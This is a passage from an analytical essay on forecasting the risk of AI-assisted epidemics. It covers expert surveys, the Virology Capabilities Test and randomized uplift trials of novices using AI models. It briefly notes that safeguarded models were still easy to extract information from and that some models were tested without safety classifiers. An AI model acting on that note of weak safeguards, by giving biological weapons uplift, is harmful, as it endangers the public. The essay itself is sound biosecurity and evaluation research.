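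The forecasters' main reply is that governments can't avoid making such estimates. A minister who funds a safeguard, or refuses to, is already assuming something about the risk. Karger argues that a published number gives people a definite claim to disagree with, and compares it to the surveys of economists' inflation forecasts that have run since the 1960s. The comparison is only partly convincing, because inflation forecasts can be checked against the actual rate. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a Metaculus employee defends probabilities, used alongside tools such as scenario planning, as a way to hold people accountable for their predictions about AI progress. Accountability is a good argument for questions about AI progress, which do resolve, but a weaker one for questions about epidemics that may never happen. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued more convincingly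 that if the probabilities are that uncertain, critics can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom.

A newer proposal is to report how much evidence supports each forecast. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends asking experts how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. One expert might be 0.3% certain of an epidemic and 99.7% certain that there will be none. Another might be 0.003% certain of an epidemic and 0.997% certain of none, and assign the remaining 99% to not knowing. Both would give 0.3% if asked for a single probability, because the ratio between the first two numbers is the same, but the second expert has far less evidence. Asking for all three numbers would show this difference,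 although years without an epidemic would be no more useful for scoring them than for scoring a single probability.

How much it matters which forecast is right depends on the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and we value each life at $8.3 million, as Righetti's figures imply. The safeguard is worth about $1.2 billion a year if the annual risk is 0.3%, and about $120 million if it is 0.03%. If it costs $50 million a year, it is worth buying at either risk. If it costs $1 billion a year, it is worth buying only at the higher risk, and no scoring rule will show in time which estimate is more accurate.

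## AI capability milestones as conditions on risk forecasts

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert forecast a 0.3% risk in 2028, which can't be graded until that year is over. The institute also asked when AI would reach certain milestones, and one of those forecasts proved wrong within months.

The Institute surveyed its 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, and published the results in July 2025. It recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, think tanks, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone and eight in laboratory biology alone. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity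 probably take the danger more seriously than most biologists do, which may have raised the medians.

Participants estimated the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, and also the risk under 13 scenarios, each assuming that AI had reached some level of capability by early 2026. In some scenarios AI did well on written questions about biology, and in others it enabled non-experts to do practical work. The table gives the experts' medians for the baseline, three of these scenarios and one combination of safeguards.

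| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make living influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |
| AI enables 10% of non-experts to make influenza virus, writes plausible attack plans and helps non-experts obtain DNA that could be misused | 2.3% |

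The last scenario has the highest risk even though it assumes that far fewer non-experts can make the virus. The experts evidently thought that attackers also lack plans and materials, so laboratory skill alone would be of limited help.

It is odder that the experts forecast a higher risk for the virology test than for the 50% scenario. An AI system that could enable half of all non-experts to make a living virus would almost certainly match virologists on written questions too, so the 50% scenario ought to be more alarming. With 46 experts, a gap of a quarter of a percentage point may just be noise. But the Institute reports that several other capabilities raised the forecast risk by about as much as the virology test did. The experts may have treated each milestone as the same evidence that AI was further along than they had thought.

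The Institute describes the generalists' results as similar to the experts', which is true of their baseline (0.38%) and roughly true of the last scenario (3%). But their median forecast rose only to 0.7% if AI passed the virology test, not quite double their baseline, whereas the experts expected a fivefold rise.

The Forecasting Research Institute also published a 95% confidence interval around each expert median in its main chart. These intervals show how much the median might change with a different group of experts, not how much the experts disagreed. In a later survey of 77 people, the Institute again found a median of 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Someone at the bottom of that range could believe that AI will multiply the risk by ten and still give a lower number than the median baseline.

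### Building and scoring the virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Each question describes the situation, often with a picture, and asks what caused the problem or what to do next.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how its staff built the test. They recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience and an average of almost six. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other virologists reviewed and edited the questions, and the writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions using web searches, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. It also left out a small part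 of virology that it considered too hazardous.

People can take the test in an open-ended or a multiple-choice format. In SecureBio's multiple-choice tests, a question can have several right answers, and the model must select all of them. This makes scores look low and differences look large. Suppose every question contains five statements to mark true or false. If errors are independent, someone who judges 74% of statements correctly will get all five right on about 22% of questions (0.74^5), and someone who judges 85% correctly will do so on about 44%.

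Those two results are close to the real ones. Virologists averaged 22.1% when SecureBio tested them on questions in the areas they considered their strongest, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test. So o3's score was about twice as high, but its advantage on each judgement may have been much smaller.

The answer key also affects what a high score means. SecureBio treats the consensus of a few virologists as the right answer. It concluded that individual virologists are worse at identifying that consensus than it had expected, and that the leading models are surprisingly good at it. A model trained on thousands of papers and forum posts may have learned what most virologists would say, which is useful in a laboratory, where people ask colleagues for the same reason. But SecureBio also found a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the key, so it can't assume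 the key is always right.

### How o3 met the condition

The scenario in the survey required AI to match a team of virologists, so beating individuals wasn't enough. After seeing how much the experts' forecasts depended on this scenario, the Institute worked with SecureBio to measure how well teams do on the test. Five teams took it, and o3 matched the best of them in April 2025. The median respondent had expected this to happen after 2030.

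According to Wish Pittsburgh, the forecasters didn't know that SecureBio was testing AI systems for this ability. The results would probably have changed their minds. In AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), commentators connected with the test report that GPT-4o outperformed 53% of the virologists, Gemini 1.5 Pro 67% and o1 89%. Google had released Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, ten months before the survey began. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* points out that public models had overtaken the experts many months before any evaluation could confirm it.

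The forecasters therefore underestimated how fast AI would improve and didn't know how good it already was, and these two mistakes are hard to separate. An organiser can avoid the second by running the test on current models before the survey and telling the forecasters the scores.

The difficulty of beating the best team also depends on how many teams there are. An AI system exactly as good as a typical team has a one in six chance of meeting the "best of five teams" standard by luck. Against 20 teams, its chance would be one in 21. A question-writer who specifies only "the top team", without the number of teams, hasn't defined how hard the standard is to meet.

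The Institute's wording also varies. Its risk question is about AI "matching" the best team, but its chart of expected dates is about when AI will "outperform" it. Luck could move a score of 44% on 322 questions by five percentage points in either direction. If a model and a team finished two points apart, most people would say they match, but the gap would be too small to be confident that either outperforms the other.

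Later models have moved further ahead, which settles the matter. TakeOverBench's online dashboard, *Biological weapons development*, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%, though its operators had not updated the figure for four months. SecureBio has since tested an unreleased model that beat every other model it had tried on the VCT. SecureBio's biologists judged in the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that GPT-5.6 Sol gave even experts meaningful help on tasks that could be misused, although it still needed human input.

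### Whether the milestone causes the risk or signals it

The experts could have had two different reasons for raising their forecasts to 1.5%. One is that an AI system that troubleshoots as well as a team of virologists could help an attacker whose experiments keep failing. Alternatively, an expert might think the test itself unimportant but reason that if AI passes it in early 2026, years before she expected, the AI systems of 2028 will be much better at everything than she expected.

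The second reason is enough to produce a fivefold rise on its own. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case the risk in 2028 is 2%, and a 90% chance that it is slow, in which case the risk is 0.1%. Her baseline is then

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.29%.

She also gives AI a 90% chance of passing the test by early 2026 if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow. If AI passes, her probability of fast progress rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or two-thirds, and her risk forecast rises to about 1.4%. Troubleshooting skill doesn't help any attacker in this example, so her forecast rises only because passing the test is evidence of fast progress.

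This difference affects whether an intervention would reduce the risk. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio gave AI developers lists of dangerous biological topics, which several used to filter their training data. Suppose that filtering made a model fail the VCT. If troubleshooting help causes the risk, the filter would reduce it. If the score is only a sign of fast progress, the forecaster in our example would still face a 2% risk, and the test would be less informative.

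An organiser could help separate the two reasons by also asking the experts to forecast the risk if AI were just as capable in general but developers had removed its knowledge of virology. If their answer was still close to 1.5%, they were treating the test mostly as a signal of general capability.

### Updating once the condition is met

Since a baseline averages over futures with and without the milestone, the median expert's numbers already implied that AI was unlikely to pass so soon. Even if she thought there was no risk at all without the milestone, the chance of reaching it could be at most 0.3 / 1.5, or 20%. If she put the risk without it at 0.25%, the chance was only (0.3 − 0.25) / (1.5 − 0.25), or 4%. (This treats the two medians as one person's beliefs, which they may not be.)

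When o3 passed the milestone, the forecaster's figures implied a new baseline of about 1.5%. The earlier 0.3% was an average mostly over futures that could no longer happen. Quoting the study's 0.3% as today's risk and its 1.5% as a warning about future AI is therefore a mistake, because the condition for the higher figure was met in April 2025.

An expert could still have good reasons to settle on a number below 1.5%. That forecast covered every way in which AI might pass, and the way it actually passed could be reassuring. If she learns that a model from February 2024 could already beat the typical virologist, she may decide that the test is easier than she had imagined, rather than that AI is more dangerous. She may also have learned other things since, such as that novices with access to mid-2025 AI models did no better in a laboratory trial than novices without it. But she needs some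 reason to leave her forecast at 0.3%, because she already forecast 1.5% if AI passed.

The best way to check whether experts did update is to ask the same people again, which Wish Pittsburgh reports the Institute planned to do. The median of 0.3% in the Institute's later survey isn't enough to tell, because that survey had a different mix of participants and different groups can have the same median by chance.

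The date in the condition is also a problem, because it is worded in two ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives the risk in 2028 if AI systems "achieved" the results in the first quarter of 2026. In its paper, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the caption of the same chart refers to an evaluation "performed" in that quarter. o3's result satisfies the caption's wording, because anyone who repeated the test in early 2026 would have seen AI pass. Under the summary's wording, the condition is strictly false, because AI achieved the results nearly a year earlier. The early result ought to raise the forecast for 2028 rather than cancel it, because attackers have had longer to learn to use the models and developers longer to improve them.

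If ten of the 13 capabilities had arrived on schedule, the Institute could score ten forecasts, but it would score them all against the same outcome, whether an epidemic occurred in 2028. It would therefore still have only one observation.

A milestone with a single threshold also stops being useful once AI passes it. Both o3 and much newer models meet this one, even though their risks may differ a lot. Organisers could instead ask for the risk at several scores, say 40%, 60% and 80% on the VCT. The forecast for the next level would still be open after AI passed the first, and people could see whether forecasters believed that higher scores meant more danger.

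### Forecasts that assume safeguards

The Institute also asked participants to assume that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus, then estimate the risk with different safeguards in place. One set of safeguards would require developers to keep the most capable AI models proprietary, so that nobody could download and modify them, and to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions it should refuse. Under the other set, major economies would require companies that sell custom-made DNA and related molecules to check their customers and look for suspicious orders.

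With both sets of measures, the median expert's estimate of the risk in the 50% scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. This drop of 0.85 percentage points is about 89% of the 0.95 points that AI had added, and is equivalent to one fewer epidemic every 118 years. In the 10% scenario, the estimate with both sets of measures was also close to the baseline. The experts therefore thought most of the extra risk from more capable AI could be avoided, which may be the study's most useful finding for a government.

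As with the rise linked to the milestone, the reduction isn't necessarily caused by the safeguards. Governments that make screening compulsory might also spend more on disease surveillance, and an expert who had that in mind would give a lower number than screening alone would justify. An expert could also give a higher number, because governments often act after a scare, and strict new laws in 2028 might mean that somebody had already attempted an attack.

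The forecast also depends on what counts as having a safeguard. Scale AI's *LLM Novice Uplift* describes a study in which non-experts used AI models on biology tasks that could be misused. Nearly 90% reported no meaningful difficulty getting the information they needed, even though the models had safeguards. If the condition requires only some protection against jailbreaks, developers could meet it without reducing the risk much. A better condition would specify a result, for example that independent testers given a week failed to get dangerous answers from the model. The experts who said 0.4% may have imagined safeguards that work, and those who imagined ordinary ones may have given higher figures.

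Estimating the effects of screening and model safeguards separately would also help. Screening works even against an attacker who uses an unprotected model, because he still has to obtain the materials. Safeguards on a model do nothing once a similar model is available without them. A government with the political support for only one of these measures can't use a forecast that assumes both to choose between them.

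### Whether a written test can stand in for laboratory skill

The VCT is a good test of one step towards making a virus: getting advice when an experiment fails. It doesn't cover the other steps, and SecureBio doesn't claim that it does. SecureBio's Mueller and Donoughe call it an open question how scores on such tests translate into changes in real-world risk.

The commentators at AI Frontiers are more confident. They consider the VCT a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability, and argue that public models increase the risk by "orders of magnitude" because they extend the skills of a few hundred leading virologists to hundreds of millions of people. That would follow if attackers lacked only skill and access to a model gave them the skill that the VCT measures. The Institute's experts, considering the same test, expected the risk to rise fivefold. Their estimate may be wrong, but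 a multiplier in the hundreds needs more support than the number of people with access to a chatbot.

SecureBio partly accepts the objection that a person needs expertise even to ask such detailed questions, but replies that manuals and AI models can help a beginner get to the point where an expert would normally have to step in. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a virologist has already chosen the relevant picture and details for each VCT question. A beginner would also have to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter and then carry out the advice by hand.

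*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that, across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The 95% confidence interval was 2.63 to 6.87, so there is little doubt that AI helped. Scale AI adds that the novices with language models did better than experts on several of these task sets. Beginners can therefore get much of a model's knowledge out of it, at least when someone has written out the problem for them. Even on computer-based tasks, though, the advantage depends on what other information people have. It largely disappeared on one long virology task, probably because the researchers had given everyone a key scientific paper.

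None of those tasks involved laboratory work, and the trial that did found no significant benefit. However, Cai (2025) reports in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that his team validated AI-written protocols in a laboratory. This is some evidence on the other side because it shows the instructions can work, but it doesn't show that a beginner could follow them.

People also have to use the models. After the VCT, SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether an AI system that matched their performance would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but all said they did not currently use language models in their work. An attacker may adopt a new tool more quickly than these virologists, but the example shows that a capability can exist well before it changes what people do.

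Another problem is that the milestone relies on a single test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the VCT among the three most common publicly described biology benchmarks, so other tests were available. The scores below, which AI Frontiers and SecureBio reported in April 2025, suggest that the choice of test mattered.

| Test | What it covers | AI model | AI score | Expert average |
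|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Troubleshooting virology experiments | o3 | 43.8% | 22.1% |
| WMDP | Concepts needed for dangerous uses of science | o1 | 87% | 60% |
| ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting common laboratory protocols | o3 | 78% | 79% |
| BioLP-bench | Troubleshooting biology protocols | o4-mini | 34% | 38% |

A question on whether AI could outperform the average expert at troubleshooting laboratory work would have resolved yes that month on the VCT and no on ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench. The three tests differ in subject, expert baseline and scoring method. A forecaster who gave 1.5% for the VCT was presumably thinking about an AI system as good as virologists rather than about these differences. The organisers used the test to decide when such a system had arrived.

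Finally, a milestone has to specify which version of the model is tested. SecureBio evaluated one version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and another that OpenAI planned to launch. On a task related to screening DNA orders, the version without safeguards set a record and the launch version refused to take part, although the two are essentially the same AI system. The version without safeguards shows what developers' staff, or a thief who stole the model, could do with it. The launch version is closer to what the public can do, unless people find a way round the refusals.

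Refusals can also make a capable model score poorly. SecureBio found that two leading models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two related biology tests. A model that refuses 60% of the questions and answers 45% of the rest correctly gets 18% overall, which would put it below the average virologist on the VCT. SecureBio corrects for this by scoring only the questions that a model answers. But if a model refuses mainly the most dangerous questions, the corrected score is weak evidence of its ability on those questions.

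Righetti avoids some of these problems by defining his milestone in terms of what people can do. His higher risk estimate applies if a randomized trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if an expert panel rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Such a trial measures whether AI advice helps people do the laboratory work, without relying on an answer key. But it is slow and expensive, whereas SecureBio can run the VCT on a new model before its release. Researchers must still choose whether to give participants the version the public will get or one without safeguards.

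## Forecasting the results of uplift studies

A randomized trial of whether AI improves people's laboratory skills is a much better subject for a forecasting question than an epidemic. It ends on a known date, the researchers can publish their measure of success in advance, and assessors can judge the results without knowing who used AI. Forecasters find out within months how accurate they were. In 2025 Active Site ran what was then the largest public trial of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its outcome and to say how different outcomes would change their forecast of a major outbreak.

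### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 novices, none of whom had spent more than two weeks practising the relevant laboratory methods. Four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Righetti, who built the lone-wolf risk model, was one of the paper's two senior authors.

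Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. All of them received four hours of training in how to use AI before being randomly assigned to an internet group or an AI group. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, videos and forums, but couldn't post questions or message anyone. The 77 people in the AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

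Participants worked alone and received goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The study also included a warm-up task in measuring liquids and a final task in measuring RNA. The main measure was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks, and anyone who dropped out counted as a failure. Two coordinators collected the samples and shuffled the two groups' samples before the assessors saw them.

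The researchers registered this measure before the trial began but later changed some details. After the last session, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They also switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before learning who was in which group, which is good practice for a trial. But the first change alters the resolution criteria of a forecasting question. It made success easier, so it can't explain why most forecasters expected too many successes. Forecasters could fairly have complained if the researchers had raised the requirement instead, so organisers should say beforehand whether the original or the final definition counts.

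### What the researchers found

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. It also gives success rates for the individual tasks.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Joining pieces of DNA | 16% | 18% |
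| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

On the main measure, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is wide because so few people succeeded, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the low rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, to about 12% of the AI group, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold uplift from those models, but not against a twofold one.

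The other results lean towards a small benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42 on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 on the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35). The researchers chose this model after low completion rates weakened their planned analysis, so its estimates deserve less weight than the main result.

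Two questions about the same trial could therefore have resolved in opposite ways. A question on whether the AI group would complete the core sequence more often resolves no, but one on whether it would do better on most of the tasks resolves yes. The AI group's lead in growing cells was not quite statistically significant among all participants (P = 0.059), but it was among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025). The second result is weak evidence because the researchers compared several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons.

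Forecasters also could not have got the main result by estimating the success rate on each core task and multiplying. The three rates multiply to about 1% for the internet group and 2% for the AI group, but 6.6% and 5.2% of participants in those groups completed all three tasks. The products are too low because success was concentrated in a few people who did well at every task, and because only those who had managed to grow cells could attempt the virus task.

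### Predictions of the result

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The table shows their median forecasts for the core sequence.

| | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Biosecurity experts | between 16% and 40% | between 8% and 30% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
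| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Chance could explain the error in the forecast for the internet group. If each of its 76 members had a 12% chance of finishing, five or fewer would finish about 9% of the time. But if each of the 77 people in the AI group had a 27% chance, four or fewer would finish about once in a million trials. At the superforecasters' 16%, a result that low would happen about once in 280 trials. All the groups of forecasters overestimated what novices would achieve with AI by more than chance is likely to explain.

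The Institute concludes that superforecasters were the most accurate group and virologists the least. This holds for success rates but not clearly for uplift, which matters at least as much for a question about AI risk. The virologists' medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.33, close to the pooled model's estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Virologists seem to have greatly overestimated novices in general while expecting a fairly modest benefit from AI. These are ratios of medians, though, and in percentage points the superforecasters expected the smaller gain.

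The differences between the groups are also noisy, and none of the Institute's comparisons was statistically significant. The closest was on the AI group's success rate, where the median forecast was 40% among virologists and 20% among everyone else, with a P value of 0.065. When the Institute repeatedly resampled the forecasters at random, the order of the three groups stayed the same in just over 75% of the draws. Everyone was also predicting the same trial, so a forecaster who generally expected novices to do badly would have scored well without any special insight into AI.

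To find the most accurate individuals, the Institute scored 12 questions about the trial with a rule for quantile forecasts, in which people give values that they think the result has a stated chance of falling below. One standard rule multiplies the distance between each value and the result by the probability the forecaster gave to the result falling on the other side of that value. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the AI group's success rate is below 10% and a 90% chance that it is below 30%. The actual rate was 5.2%, below both values. Her penalty is 0.9 × 4.8, or 4.3, for the lower value and 0.1 × 24.8, or 2.5, for the upper one. If she had said 3% and 10% instead, her total penalty would have been 0.7. The penalty is therefore lowest for narrow ranges close to the actual result.

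The top fifth consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Their median forecast for a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everybody. The middle half of the top fifth's forecasts ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a much wider range than the gap between those medians, so people who had forecast the trial accurately did not agree much more closely on the risk.

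### From laboratory skill to the risk of an epidemic

The outbreak question covered any human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damages. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By the Forecasting Research Institute's own count, only 26 of the 65 lowered their estimates, while 30 made no change and nine raised them, although the institute summarises this as most forecasters revising their estimates slightly downwards.

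Even this small fall may not be entirely due to the trial, because forecasters also saw each other's predictions before answering again. The Institute reports that their new answers covered a much narrower range and interprets this as growing consensus, but some of the narrowing may be due to people moving towards the group. The organisers could have separated the two effects by showing half of the forecasters only the trial's results.

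The Institute also asked people what they would forecast if researchers repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median outbreak forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did and the internet group stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if 50% did. These forecasts are more useful than the update itself, because they commit people in advance to how much a worrying result would change their estimate of the risk.

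The three medians lie close to a straight line, with the risk rising by about 0.02 percentage points for each extra percentage point of novices who succeed. If we extend that line back to the point where no novices succeed, the risk is still 0.2%. This crude calculation suggests that forecasters think most of today's risk comes from accidents, governments and trained attackers rather than novices. That would explain why they lowered their outbreak forecasts much less than their forecasts of whether novices could make a virus from start to finish.

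However, the conditional forecasts don't fit well with the others. Before the results, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed in 2025 and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. A 25% success rate a year later should hardly have changed that estimate, yet it raised the median to 0.7%. If the conditional forecasts instead came from the second survey, the mismatch is at low success rates. By then the median forecaster expected 7% to succeed in a 2026 trial and put the risk at 0.2%, so a 5% success rate should not have raised it to 0.3%. Medians can be inconsistent even when each person's forecasts are consistent, and forecasters in the first survey may have been reacting to the fivefold gap between the trial's two arms. Before publishing a curve, organisers could check whether each forecaster's own answers are consistent.

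### Forecasts for a repeat

After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if they repeated it in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts ranged from 6% to 7.5% for 2026 and from 8% to 15% for 2030.

The range for 2026 is so narrow that, in another AI group of 77 people, only a result of exactly five successes would fall inside it. If the true rate were 7%, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from two to ten successes. A trial of the same size would therefore provide little evidence about whether 7% was a better forecast than 11%. Reliably distinguishing those two rates would take about 800 people in each AI group. A trial with 77 people in the AI group would almost certainly detect a jump to 25%, the result that would matter most for the risk forecast.

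No repeat appears to have been published as of early November 2026. The closest new study is in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's Beam model or a rival model, Kimi K3. The study involved no laboratory work, and because every participant used an AI model, it can't measure uplift over the internet alone. Reflection reports that its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

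In an essay for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, one of the trial's organisers proposes running such trials every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four leading models while it was under way. The organiser argues that the main obstacle is finding people who can run trials well, rather than money. The forecast for 2026 specifies a date and a measure, but it can't be resolved until someone runs another trial.

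Evidence from the original trial suggests that 7% may be too low. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. It looks at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and then join them by hand. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group asked for the right materials. Only 12 of those 56 finished, so lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

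But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, of which only some were right. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. If only those 29 had a real chance, the success rate was 41%, not 21%. AI can choose the pieces without touching any equipment, but the models often chose wrongly. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

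Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If all 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials had received correct advice, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. If completions of the whole core sequence rose in proportion, from four to about eight, the rate would be 11%, which is what forecasters expected in 2030. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands, but it shows how much one fixable mistake could have affected the result.

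Other features of the trial could have biased the result in either direction. Participants received a working laboratory and all their materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But they had only 156 hours and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. They also may not have used AI well. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a model can comment on a photograph of an experiment. However, people who used AI more were not significantly better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

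### Novices at a computer

In the same month that Hong and colleagues published their results, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported a much larger gain of 4.16 on computer-based tasks. The models were mostly from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better AI can't explain the difference.

Part of the gap comes from how the two teams express their results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports an odds ratio of 4.16, but accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the same scale, the two studies' intervals overlap slightly, although the published ones, 2.63 to 6.87 for the computer tasks and 0.74 to 2.62 for a typical laboratory task, do not. At a starting accuracy of 5%, odds 2.63 times as high mean an accuracy only about 2.4 times as high,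 which is below 2.62.

The written questions and the coding tasks also had different participants. Ten people without a science background answered all the written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The result for those questions therefore depends heavily on ten people, although each served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding tasks, typically one each. Some participants had tested AI models before.

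Even so, the gains were large. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which is above the virologists' average. But the models alone often outscored the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% alone, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. Novices probably use even less of a model's knowledge in a laboratory.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That fits the two headline results, but the mistakes Rodriguez and colleagues found fit less well, because they were in choosing pieces of DNA, the digital part of the laboratory trial. In the computer study, the biggest gain was on a coding task about DNA fragments, where people scored 77.8% with AI and 16.7% without. Those participants could program, which may have helped them give the models the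 right information and check the answers. Uplift may therefore depend partly on whether people know how to use AI for a task, not just on whether the task is digital or physical.

The question "Will a 2026 study find that AI at least doubles novices' success at biology tasks?" would resolve yes on the computer study and no on the laboratory trial. The question-writer must specify whether the work is physical, and whether "doubles" refers to odds or success rates.

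### Whether novices are the right people to test

The case for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts, so a small rise in their ability could matter a lot. They are also easier to compare with one another than experts are, because experts differ widely in what they already know. The METR essay adds that people used to disagree about how much novices could do without AI, and the trial has provided a baseline.

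Some biosecurity researchers think that baseline is less reassuring than it seems. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not rely on attackers' inexperience for protection. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher. But fewer than a fifth managed either of the other core tasks, and hardly anyone managed all three.

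Another objection is that trained people may be more dangerous than novices and better placed to benefit from AI. They know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so AI might help them well before it helps novices. If the FBI was right, such a person sent the anthrax letters. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 novices and ten trained biologists would attempt an attack. If AI raised the novices' chance of success from 0.01% to 0.05%, it would add 0.4 expected successful attacks, while raising the biologists' chance from 5% to 10% would add 0.5. A trial could therefore find almost no uplift among novices even if AI was adding substantially to the risk.

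Testing trained people is harder because, according to the METR essay, they are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define in original research, and the work needs closer oversight. To account for differences in skill, researchers could have each person do one task with AI and a similar one without it, with half of them using AI first. They would then compare each person's two results, as in the written part of the computer study. Forecasters could predict the result of such a trial in the same way, and organisers could again ask how it would change the outbreak forecast. If the same result changed that forecast much more when it came from trained people than from novices, it would show that forecasters think the risk depends more on trained people.

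## Splitting the risk into stages

Whether novices or trained biologists pose more of a danger depends on how many of each there are, how often they would try and how often they would succeed. Most forecasters combine these judgements in their heads and report one number. Righetti, whose lone wolves act alone or in groups of up to five, writes the steps down and multiplies them:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D.

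- A is the number of people with a given level of training who could afford the equipment.
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory.
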